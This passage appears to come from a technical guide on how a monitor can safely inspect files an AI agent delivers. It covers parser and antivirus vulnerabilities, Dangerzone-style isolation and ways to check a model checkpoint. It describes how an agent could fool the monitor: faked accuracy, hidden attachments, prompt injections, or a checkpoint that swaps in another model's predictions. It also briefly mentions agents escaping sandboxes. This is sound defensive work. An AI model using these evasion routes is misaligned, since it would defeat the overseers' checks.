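with open("report.ipynb", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    notebook = json.load(f)

with open("code.txt", "w", encoding="utf-8") as out:
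    for cell in notebook["cells"]:
        if cell["cell_type"] == "code":
            out.write("".join(cell["source"]) + "\n\n")
```

The script ignores metadata, Markdown, raw cells and stored outputs, so none of the sixteen routes in the 2021 report reaches `code.txt`. The nbconvert option for clearing outputs is a poor substitute because it leaves the metadata and Markdown in place and overwrites the original file, which destroys the agent's claimed results. The monitor can save those results and the Markdown to a separate text file in the same way. If the monitor is a language model, that text and the comments in the code could still contain a prompt injection.

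The script stops with an error on notebooks in formats older than version 4, because they are laid out differently. The monitor can then ask the agent for a notebook in a current format.

In the third step, the monitor opens `code.txt` in a plain text editor and looks for code that reads files unrelated to the task, contacts other machines or installs software. It also checks that the code calculates the accuracy instead of just printing 0.94. In a notebook, a line starting with an exclamation mark is a command for the operating system, and one starting with a percent sign is a command for Jupyter. Ordinary Python rejects both, so the monitor has less to check if the company requires the agent to write plain Python.

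**4. The monitor runs the text on an isolated machine.** It copies `code.txt`, the classifier's weights and a set of test images to a disposable machine with no passwords or keys to steal and no network connection. The agent should never have seen the test images, because it could have fitted the classifier to any it had seen. Running `code.txt` instead of the notebook ensures that the monitor runs exactly the code it has read.

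The monitor should bring back only plain text from the isolated machine and shouldn't connect its everyday browser to a Jupyter server there. JupyterLab trusts the outputs of a cell that the user has just run, so a script in those outputs would run in the monitor's browser, outside the isolation. The connecting program may have flaws too. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-59831* describes how GitHub's command-line tool, before version 2.96.0, opened a Jupyter address supplied by a remote machine without checking it properly, so a malicious machine could run commands on the computer that had connected to it.

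**6. Compare the results.** If the code gives 0.81, the agent may have invented the 0.94, but there are innocent explanations. The new images may be harder, so the monitor should also run the code on the agent's original test images. The agent may also have run the notebook's cells out of order, whereas `code.txt` runs them from top to bottom. Each code cell stores an execution count that shows when it last ran, so the monitor can repeat the test in that order. The agent could have falsified the counts too, but if no order gives a result close to 0.94 on the original images, the monitor can report that it could not reproduce the agent's result.

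## Documents that attack parsers and virus scanners

The agent's third file is a PDF that summarises its results. A PDF can contain fonts, images, forms, scripts and attached files, and an office document can contain much the same. Each part has its own format and usually its own parser. Even a program that only extracts the text needs several of these parsers, because a PDF stores text as character codes and the font determines which letter each code stands for. Any attached file needs parsing too, and it may be an archive or an email with its own attachments.

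Apache Tika, a free Java program that identifies files and extracts their text, has had flaws in many of its parsers. Apache Tika's *Security* lists almost 60 that the developers have fixed, though the list is incomplete. They were in the code for fonts, images, spreadsheets, music, archives and scientific data. About four-fifths of them allowed a file to make the program hang, crash or run out of memory. The others are more serious, such as a deserialization flaw in the parser for MATLAB data files. Many of the flaws were in other people's libraries, so Tika's developers could not have found them by reviewing their own code.

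### A PDF that loads a pickle

The Python library pdfminer.six extracts text from PDFs. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean fonts, it may need a CMap, a table that translates character codes. The library includes a folder of standard CMaps, so a PDF only has to name the one it uses. Until the end of 2025, these CMaps were compressed pickle files.

CVE-2025-64512 was a flaw in how the library turned the name into a path. The library added `.pickle.gz` to the name, joined the result to the path of the CMap folder and loaded whatever file was there. According to MITRE's *pdfminer.six vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted PDF Input* (2025), a PDF could give a path to another folder instead of a plain name. An absolute path overrode the CMap folder, as in the archive attacks. The library then loaded a pickle the PDF's author had chosen, and the pickle machine ran the calls in it.

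This attack combines a reference to an outside file with a format that carries instructions. The PDF itself contained no code, so a search for scripts in it would have found nothing. The library's developers probably thought loading pickles was safe because they had supplied all the CMaps themselves, but the PDF's author could choose which file the library loaded.

The attacker also needed a malicious pickle in a place the library could read. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1762* (2026) describes this as harder on Linux and macOS, where the pickle had to be on the victim's machine already, at a path the attacker knew when writing the PDF. On Windows, a path can refer to a folder on another machine, so the attacker could keep the pickle on a remote server. The flaw has a severity of 8.6 out of 10. In the MITRE record, CISA notes that a demonstration existed but doesn't consider the attack easy to automate.

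A company whose monitor receives archives may meet the Linux condition without realising it. If the company always unpacked its agent's work into the same folder, an agent that knew the folder's path could put the pickle in the archive beside the PDF and write that path into the PDF. Unpacking each archive into a new, randomly named folder also prevents this.

The developers' first fix, in version 20251107, made the library ignore any requested file whose real location was outside the CMap folder. The copy of the change that Debian adopted shows that the library still loaded any file inside the folder as a pickle, so the fix did not deal with the instructions a pickle can contain.

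A second advisory, CIRCL's *ghsa-f83h-ghpp-7wcc* (2025), appeared on the day of the first fix and explained why it wasn't enough. The setting `CMAP_PATH` can direct pdfminer.six to other folders. An untrusted user who can write to one of them can leave a malicious pickle there, and the new check accepts it because the folder is approved. In the advisory's demonstration, an ordinary user ran code as root this way, but this depended on `CMAP_PATH` pointing to a shared upload folder. That setup is probably rare, so the remaining flaw was narrower than the original.

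The advisory recommended that the library stop using pickle, and version 20251230 replaced the pickles with JSON. A malicious JSON table might make the library extract the wrong letters, but it can't call a function. NVD's *CVE-2025-70559 Detail* (2026) attributes the second flaw to the incomplete first patch.

Some users waited much longer for the full fix. *pdfminer security update* (Lamb, 2026) announced it for Debian 11 on 8 January. After that release, Debian's *CVE-2025-70559* still listed the packages for Debian 12 and 13 as vulnerable because they had only the first fix. A monitor running on either version could still have been loading CMaps as pickles, even with every available update installed.

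### Tika and the forms inside PDFs

Many companies use Tika to extract text from documents for AI systems. Other software then splits the text into short pieces and stores them where a language model can search them. In August 2025 the Tika developer Tim Allison announced a critical flaw in how it read forms in PDFs.

Some PDF forms use XFA, which describes the form in XML, a text format for structured data. XML lets a document define an entity, a short name that the parser replaces with longer text. The text of an external entity comes from another file or a web address. Allison (2025) warned in *CVE-2025-54988* that an attacker could use external entities in a crafted form to read sensitive data or make Tika send requests to internal systems or outside servers.

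Like the HDF5 files in the July attack, the form made the software reading it fetch data that the form's author had no right to see. A monitor that never showed the agent the extracted text would have been safer than Hugging Face's preview service, but Tika could still have sent the requests. This kind of weakness was not new, since Tika's list of past flaws includes external entity vulnerabilities in several of its parsers in 2016.

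The August announcement named only Tika's PDF module as affected. In December, *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) corrected this and gave the same flaw a second identifier. The faulty code was in another component, tika-core, so anyone who had upgraded the PDF module without also upgrading tika-core to version 3.2.2 was still vulnerable. The August announcement also didn't mention that the old 1.x releases keep the PDF parser in a different package, tika-parsers. An automatic check that compared installed packages with the August list would have missed both the partly upgraded installations and the 1.x ones for more than three months. Ubuntu fixed its packaged version of Tika on 27 May 2026 (Ubuntu, *USN-8324-1*, 2026).

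*CVE-2026-66755* (Allison, 2026) describes another Tika flaw, in the parser for ISA-Tab, a format that describes a scientific study in several linked files. The main file lists the others by name. An attacker could list a name that led outside the dataset's folder to another file on the machine, and Tika would add that file's contents to the extracted text. The attacker first had to put files in a folder that Tika would read, which an agent can do by delivering an archive. Upgrading from Tika 3.2.2 to 3.3.2 fixes the flaw.

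### Unstructured and email attachments

Unstructured, a Python library, does the same kind of work as Tika and also splits the text into pieces. It uses pdfminer.six for some PDF processing, so a company that uses Unstructured can depend on pdfminer.six without having chosen it. The flaw CVE-2025-64712 was in Unstructured's code for Outlook emails saved as .msg files.

To extract text from an attachment, Unstructured first saved it in a temporary folder under the name given in the email, without removing folder references from that name. An attachment called `../reports/verdict.txt` would end up in a neighbouring `reports` folder and replace any file already there with that name. Attias (2026) points out in *DESTRUCTURED* that, as with archives, writing files this way usually lets the attacker run code too. What the attacker can do depends on what the account running Unstructured is allowed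 to change.

MITRE's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8. OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026) notes that the attack works only when `process_attachments` is set to True. Users who couldn't upgrade could turn the setting off. The fix in version 0.18.18 keeps only the last part of each attachment's name. SemanticDiff's *fix* shows that the developers made the same change for ordinary email files and added 17 tests.

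Attias works for Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, and reports that 87 percent of Fortune 1000 companies use Unstructured. This is a vendor's figure, and it covers any use of the library. Far fewer of those companies probably use it to extract text from attachments to Outlook emails sent by strangers. CISA knew of no exploitation when the record came out.

Unstructured's developers released the fix on 7 November 2025 but didn't publish the vulnerability until 3 February 2026. Attias reports that they were waiting for large customers to update the copies on their own servers. For those 88 days, users of the free library had no advisory telling them to upgrade. But the title of the public code change described it as preventing path traversal through attachment names, so an attacker who followed the project's changes could have learned of the flaw before most users did.

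### Virus scanners as targets

The company might scan the PDF for viruses before extracting its text, but the scanner has to read the same complicated formats, and often many more. Security researchers have been finding dangerous flaws in such scanners for years.

In May 2017, researchers at Google's Project Zero found a vulnerability in Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine, which Windows Defender and several other products shared. The engine included a JavaScript interpreter to run suspicious scripts and observe what they did. The interpreter failed to check the type of a value before using it, so a crafted script could corrupt memory. According to a copy of Project Zero's report hosted on Vulners, the engine also included code for dozens of obscure archive formats and emulators for several kinds of processor, all of which an attacker could reach.

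Microsoft (2017) warned that scanning a crafted file could run code as LocalSystem, an account with almost complete control of a Windows computer. The antivirus engine had no sandbox, and it scanned files automatically as they arrived, so the victim didn't have to open anything. According to another copy of the report, on Exploit-DB, an unread email was enough to reach the engine. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an ordinary document viewer has to persuade somebody to open the document, and then usually gets only that person's permissions. Neither limit applied to attacks on the antivirus engine, on every machine that used its default settings.

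Microsoft released an emergency update on 8 May, as CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* records. Later that month it fixed eight more flaws that Project Zero had found in the engine, three of which could let an attacker run code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Issues Out-of-Band Security Update*. In October 2018 Microsoft introduced a version of Windows Defender that could do its riskiest parsing in a sandbox.

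ExifTool, a free program that reads the metadata in photographs and documents, had a different kind of flaw. It is written in Perl, which, like Python, can run text as code. When ExifTool read a note in a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents, it ran part of the note's text as Perl code to convert special characters. Its check on that text was faulty, so an attacker could put commands in the note and ExifTool would run them. Version 12.24 fixed this flaw, CVE-2021-22204, in April 2021.

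ExifTool identifies a file by its contents, so a DjVu file with a photograph's extension could also trigger the flaw. This exposed GitLab, a service for storing code, because it used ExifTool to remove metadata from uploaded pictures. Attackers used the flaw to take over GitLab servers whose owners hadn't updated them.

In 2022 the security company Cysource reported that it had uploaded a malicious file to VirusTotal and used it to run commands on the machines that scanned it. VirusTotal's founder replied that the machines belonged to other companies, which had received the file for analysis. If so, one upload attacked several organisations' inspection tools, possibly including some the uploader did not know about.

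A more recent memory bug in a scanner is CVE-2025-20260, a 2025 flaw in how ClamAV handles PDFs. It affected only installations with the maximum file size set to at least 1,024 megabytes, far above the default, and the limit on total scanned data set to at least 1,025 megabytes. Few people need such high limits for email, but somebody who scans large checkpoints might. Versions 1.4.3 and 1.0.9 fix the flaw. If ClamAV runs under its own account with few permissions, code that exploits the flaw also wouldn't automatically control the whole machine, as it would have with Microsoft's engine in 2017.

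### What each remedy prevents

Developers and users have four main ways to make document parsing safer. The table compares their effects on the causes of file attacks.

| Remedy | Instructions in a file | Outside references | Parser bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing features | Prevents attacks through the removed feature | Prevents attacks through the removed feature | Removes the bugs in that feature's code |
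| Memory-safe languages | No effect | No effect | Prevent most memory corruption, but not hangs or faulty logic |
| Fuzzing | Rarely finds these flaws | Rarely finds these flaws | Finds many bugs, but can't show that none remain |
| Lower privileges | Limit what the instructions can do | Limit which files and addresses the program can reach | Limit the damage after an attack succeeds |

Removing a feature is the most dependable of these when nobody needs it. The pdfminer.six developers could drop pickle without losing anything, because a CMap is only a table. A company can similarly install fewer parsers in its monitor. If it expects only PDFs from its agent, it can leave out Tika's scientific module, which contains the ISA-Tab flaw. If the company turns off attachments in Unstructured, the monitor won't check them, so it should report that they exist and that it didn't read them. Otherwise,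 an agent could hide whatever it wanted in an attachment.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python check that a program stays within the memory belonging to each object. These checks would have prevented the memory corruption in ClamAV's PDF parser, but they don't stop a program from following a malicious file path or running text as code. pdfminer.six and Unstructured are written in Python, Tika in Java and ExifTool in Perl, and their flaws would have been just as serious in Rust. Tika's long list of hangs and crashes also shows that a parser in a safe language can easily fail to return a verdict.

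In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program large amounts of malformed input and records what makes it fail. Project Zero repeatedly crashed Microsoft's engine this way. A fuzzer normally detects a flaw when the program crashes or hangs, but pdfminer.six did neither when it loaded a pickle from the wrong folder. Testers can also look for such cases, for instance by recording every file the parser opens, but they first have to decide which files it is allowed to open.

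Apache Tika uses fuzzing and also tests each release on about two million files collected from the web. The second test is good at catching changes that break the extraction of ordinary documents, but it is less likely to reveal an attack because few ordinary documents contain one.

Lower privileges help with all three causes because they don't depend on anybody having already found the flaw. Apache Tika's *Security Model* advises users to assume that a hostile file may take over the parsing process, and to run Tika in a sandbox with limited permissions and network access. Tika 4 can read each document in a separate process, so that a crash doesn't stop the program that requested the text. But that process normally has the same permissions as the user who started it, so an external entity in a PDF form could still read the user's files unless the operating system or a container prevented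 it.

For the agent's PDF, the monitor could run the extractor under an account that can read only that file and the extractor's own code, with no network connection and no stored passwords. It should also limit time, memory and disk space. A malicious pickle would then have nothing valuable to steal, but it could still control the extracted text. The extractor might return a summary that differs from the one on the page, or text containing a prompt injection. If the same process read the next PDF, the pickle could falsify the text extracted from that one as well.

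The monitor should therefore start a fresh process for each document, discard that process afterwards, and treat the text as something the agent might have written. It can compare the text with an image of each page, but the program that draws the page is also a parser and needs the same isolation. Some isolation tools return only the pixels of each page, which at least keeps the original fonts, forms and attachments off the monitor's machine.

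## Opening untrusted files in isolation: the Dangerzone design

Dangerzone is a free isolation tool for people who have to open documents from strangers. Micah Lee, a journalist and security engineer, wrote it in 2020 for reporters at The Intercept, an American news site. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit, has maintained it since 2022. The idea came from Qubes OS, an operating system that can turn a PDF into images inside a disposable virtual machine.

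Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone receives favorable audit* explains that the developers assume attackers will eventually take over the software that opens the document. The developers therefore focus on limiting what an attacker can do next.

### From document to pixels

Suppose the company in the opening example gives its agent's PDF to Dangerzone. The main program never opens the file. It starts a sandbox with no network connection and sends it the file's bytes. A drawing library in the sandbox turns each page into pixels. If the file is an office document, LibreOffice first converts it to PDF. The main program receives the pixels and builds a new PDF from them. If the user wants searchable text, an optical character recognition (OCR) program reads it from the page images.

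Freedom of the Press Foundation's *dangerzone-insecure-conversion* describes the fixed layout of the sandbox's output. The output starts with a four-byte page count. Each page then has four bytes for its width, four for its height and three for each pixel's colour. At 150 dots per inch, an A4 page measures about 1,240 by 1,754 pixels, so its pixel data takes 1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes. A two-page document takes 4 + 2 × (8 + 6,524,880) = 13,049,780 bytes. The main program only has to check the page count, widths and heights to know how many bytes to read, and any value of the remaining bytes is a valid colour.

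Dangerzone's sandbox returns pixels rather than a finished PDF. In the FOSDEM talk *Dangerzone containers that contain containers that contain attackers* (2025), a Dangerzone maintainer explains that a malicious document in control of the sandbox could otherwise return another malicious PDF. The user would then open that PDF outside the sandbox, believing it was clean, and the attack would succeed without anything having escaped the sandbox. The sandbox also reports errors as numbers, which the main program looks up in its own list.

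Before version 0.4.2, Dangerzone also let text out by printing the container's log messages in the user's terminal, the window for typing commands. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-39342*, a compromised container could use control characters in those messages to fake other messages or change the window's title. Such text can do more harm in some terminals. In April 2026 a security team disclosed a flaw in iTerm2, a popular terminal program, that made it act on untrusted output. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) reports that in a test, Dangerzone replaced the control characters with harmless symbols. Control characters in a monitor's logs need to be replaced too, because those logs also carry data out of the sandbox.

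### The audit and later flaws

The security company Include Security examined Dangerzone over 12 days in December 2023. Its report, *Security Assessment of Dangerzone’s Web and Client Applications* (2024), lists three low-risk findings and seven informational ones (suggestions with little or no direct risk). The auditors opened a command line inside the containers and tried to break out, but failed.

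The auditors found an outdated copy of Ghostscript, a program for processing PDFs, with a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. They classed the finding as informational, their lowest rating, because an attacker who exploited the flaw would still be inside the container. The developers fixed it during the audit anyway. In December 2024 they also warned about flaws in a media library (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *Dangerzone 0.8.1 is out*, 2024). Since version 0.10.0, users can let the sandbox update itself without waiting for a new release of the whole program.

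The auditors also suggested that carefully chosen pixels might exploit a flaw in the OCR program, but they had no time to try it. Dangerzone then ran OCR and rebuilt the PDF in a second container, but in November 2024 the developers moved both steps out of the container and onto the user's machine. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.8.0 is out* (2024) calls the new arrangement no less safe, because the boundary around the first sandbox hasn't changed. That is reasonable for writing a PDF from pixels, which is simple. But OCR is more complicated, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in it would no longer need to escape a container. A monitor that can read page images directly can leave OCR off.

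### What an attacker must break to get out

Programs open files, use the network and start other programs by making requests called system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container is a group of ordinary programs that can see only the parts of the machine the kernel exposes to them. They still share that kernel with everything else on the machine, so a kernel bug may let them escape the container.

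gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024), in *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone*, describe how it answers the container's system calls itself and makes only a few of its own to the real kernel. It can't even open a file directly, and has to ask a separate, also restricted, process. gVisor is smaller than the Linux kernel, and its developers wrote it in Go, a memory-safe language.

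A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, running on hardware that a program called a hypervisor simulates or shares out.

| Sandbox | What code inside can reach | What an attacker must break |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, with some system calls blocked | The host's kernel, or the software that sets up containers |
| gVisor | gVisor's replacement kernel | gVisor, then the host's kernel |
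| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and virtual hardware | The hypervisor |

The difference between the first two rows mattered in April 2026, when researchers disclosed copy.fail, a Linux kernel flaw dating from 2017 that lets any ordinary user become root. Dangerzone's developers ran the published exploit inside their sandbox, and it failed because gVisor doesn't implement the faulty part of the kernel. This was one test of one exploit, but similar kernel flaws are fairly common, and gVisor blocks many of them.

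Attackers can also escape a badly configured container without a kernel bug, as an agent did at Hugging Face in July. Tanto Security describes a similar weakness in Judge0, a service that runs code submitted by users. Judge0's sandbox ran inside a container with special privileges, so code that escaped the sandbox could probably take over the host as well.

A virtual machine can have the same kind of gap. A training exercise from iximiuz Labs has a small virtual machine that isolates programs and files well but can still contact services on its host over the network. One of these services, Docker's control interface, gives anyone who reaches it the equivalent of root access. Processor flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown are another problem, because a virtual machine runs on the same physical processor as its host.

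On Windows and Macs, Dangerzone combines all three kinds of sandbox by running gVisor in a container inside a Linux virtual machine. The virtual machine is needed mainly because gVisor requires Linux. It adds less protection than the table suggests because the virtual machine's kernel could reach the user's other files, as Métaireau and colleagues note. The Foundation accepts such compromises because journalists need a program that installs easily on a laptop. A company setting up a monitor could instead run gVisor in a disposable virtual machine that shares no folders with its host.

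In December 2025 the Freedom of the Press Foundation offered rewards for breaking each layer of Dangerzone: $300 for the sandbox that opens the document, $1,000 for the container around it and $1,700 for the host (*Pwning Santa before the bad guys do*, 2025). The developers expected somebody to claim the $300 reward. They admitted that the sums were far too small to attract anyone with a valuable gVisor or kernel exploit, so an unclaimed prize would be little evidence that the outer layers are secure.

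### Checking a checkpoint the same way

Suppose the agent's classifier sorts images into ten classes, and its checkpoint is a pickle file that PyTorch's restricted loader rejects. The company wants to measure the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 test images. The monitor could take the following steps, each of which addresses at least one of the three bad outcomes: a false "clean" verdict, no verdict, or an attacker taking control of the tool.

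| Step | What the monitor does | Outcome it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch | Downloads the file outside the sandbox without opening it, and records its hash (a short fingerprint of its bytes) | Attacker's control: the download keys stay outside. False verdict: the verdict applies only to the file with that hash |
| 2. Open | Loads the file in a new sandbox with no credentials or network, and runs the model on the images | Attacker's control: malicious code finds nothing to steal and nowhere to send it |
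| 3. Limit | Stops the sandbox after ten minutes, or if it exceeds 8 GB of memory | No verdict: a stalled check ends and counts as a failure |
| 4. Return | Accepts one byte per image, giving the predicted class | Attacker's control: the result can't carry an attack file out |
| 5. Validate | Checks for exactly 1,000 bytes, each from 0 to 9, then calculates the accuracy outside | Attacker's control and false verdict: the sandbox doesn't write the verdict |
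| 6. Destroy | Deletes the sandbox and everything in it | False verdict: this file can't affect the check of the next one |

In the first step, the monitor should choose the name it saves the file under. The Foundation's developers fixed a flaw in another of their tools, SecureDrop Client, which trusted file names from a server that an attacker might control. NVD's *CVE-2026-35465* (2026) classifies the flaw as path traversal.

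Dangerzone's settings are a good model for the second step. They turn off the network, remove almost every special permission and delete the container after use. The main program sends the document to the container as a stream of bytes, so the container doesn't need access to any of the user's folders.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Changelog* records that the developers removed Dangerzone's time limit, so the monitor has to add its own. Without one, an unattended monitor would wait indefinitely for a hung conversion that a person could cancel. The memory limit matters too, because a crafted file can use up all the machine's memory, as with the flaw in pypdf, a Python library for PDFs, that GCVE's *CVE-2026-28351* (2026) describes.

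The correct labels for the test images stay outside the sandbox, so malicious code can't simply report an accuracy of 94 percent. If it guesses at random among ten equally common classes, it will score about 10 percent.

The result is too small to hold much stolen data. A thousand digits from 0 to 9 can carry at most 1,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3,322 bits, or about 415 bytes. But that is enough for several passwords, so secrets still need to stay out of the sandbox, especially if the company sends the results back to the agent.

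### What isolation costs

Converting a document to pixels removes detail. Dangerzone can't determine whether a file is safe, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone for Journalists* points out. It only makes a safe copy, which is enough for a journalist who wants to read the document. A monitor judging the agent's honesty may need what the copy leaves out, such as hidden text, metadata, attachments or a spreadsheet's formulas. The copy also keeps everything visible on the page, including any sentence meant as a prompt injection. Some files have no useful pixel version. Dangerzone doesn't handle audio or video, according to *Digital safety*, a guide from Reporters Without Borders.

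Isolation also slows checks down. gVisor delays programs that make many system calls, and a monitor that handles thousands of files has to start a new sandbox for each. Better software can recover some of the time. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.11.0 released* (2026) reports that, in the Foundation's own tests, OCR was up to six times faster when it ran on several pages at once. Large models often need a graphics processor, and giving the sandbox access to one exposes the processor's driver to attack.

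A monitor can measure an image classifier's accuracy without a network, but some tests need live systems, such as measuring how well an agent researches a question on the web. The monitor can provide imitation websites inside the sandbox, though an agent that recognises them may behave differently. Malicious code that downloads its main program from a server will also fail without a network, so seeing nothing malicious during a run doesn't show that the file is harmless. If the monitor does allow a connection, the agent may use it to escape the sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

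The most serious limit is that malicious code in the sandbox can still falsify the result. The checkpoint could contain a second, better classifier and return that classifier's predictions. If the monitor is looking for a hidden flaw, the code could return normal predictions on the images that would reveal it. The 1,000 bytes would pass validation in both cases. A compromised Dangerzone sandbox could likewise return pictures of a different document.

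The company can reduce this problem by making a safe copy, as Dangerzone does. The sandbox returns the weights instead of predictions, as plain numbers in the shapes that the company's own network definition requires. The monitor checks the total length, which is 75 million four-byte numbers for a 300-megabyte classifier, then saves the numbers as a safetensors file and runs all its tests on that file. If the company discards the checkpoint and uses only this copy, it has tested the weights it will use, even if the sandbox changed them. This doesn't help when the monitor has to judge the original checkpoint, for example on a model hub where other people will download it.

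### Adding a second parser

A monitor that has to judge the original file can read it again with an independent parser in a separate sandbox and compare the results. For the checkpoint, the second parser could follow the pickle's instructions for rebuilding arrays but replace every other call with a harmless placeholder. The monitor would then load the resulting weights into its own network definition and run the same 1,000 images. A few predictions may differ because of rounding. If hundreds differ, the monitor would have reason to withhold a "clean" verdict, because the first sandbox may have returned another model's answers or the checkpoint may change its own weights while loading.

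The comparison works only if the parsers fail in different ways. Two PDF programs may use the same font library, so one malicious font could compromise both. Two complete implementations of the pickle virtual machine would both run the file author's code, even if different teams had written them, and that code could make both return the same false answer.

Disagreement between parsers doesn't prove that a file is malicious either, because parsers differ in which formatting errors they tolerate. Trail of Bits' *PDF is Broken* (2021) notes that some PDF parsers report an error if a file's opening marker doesn't appear in the first 1,024 bytes. A harmless but badly made PDF could fail in one parser and open in another. Even if both parsers produce the same result, the program someone later uses to open the file may read it differently, so the monitor should include that program, in the same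 version, among the parsers it compares.
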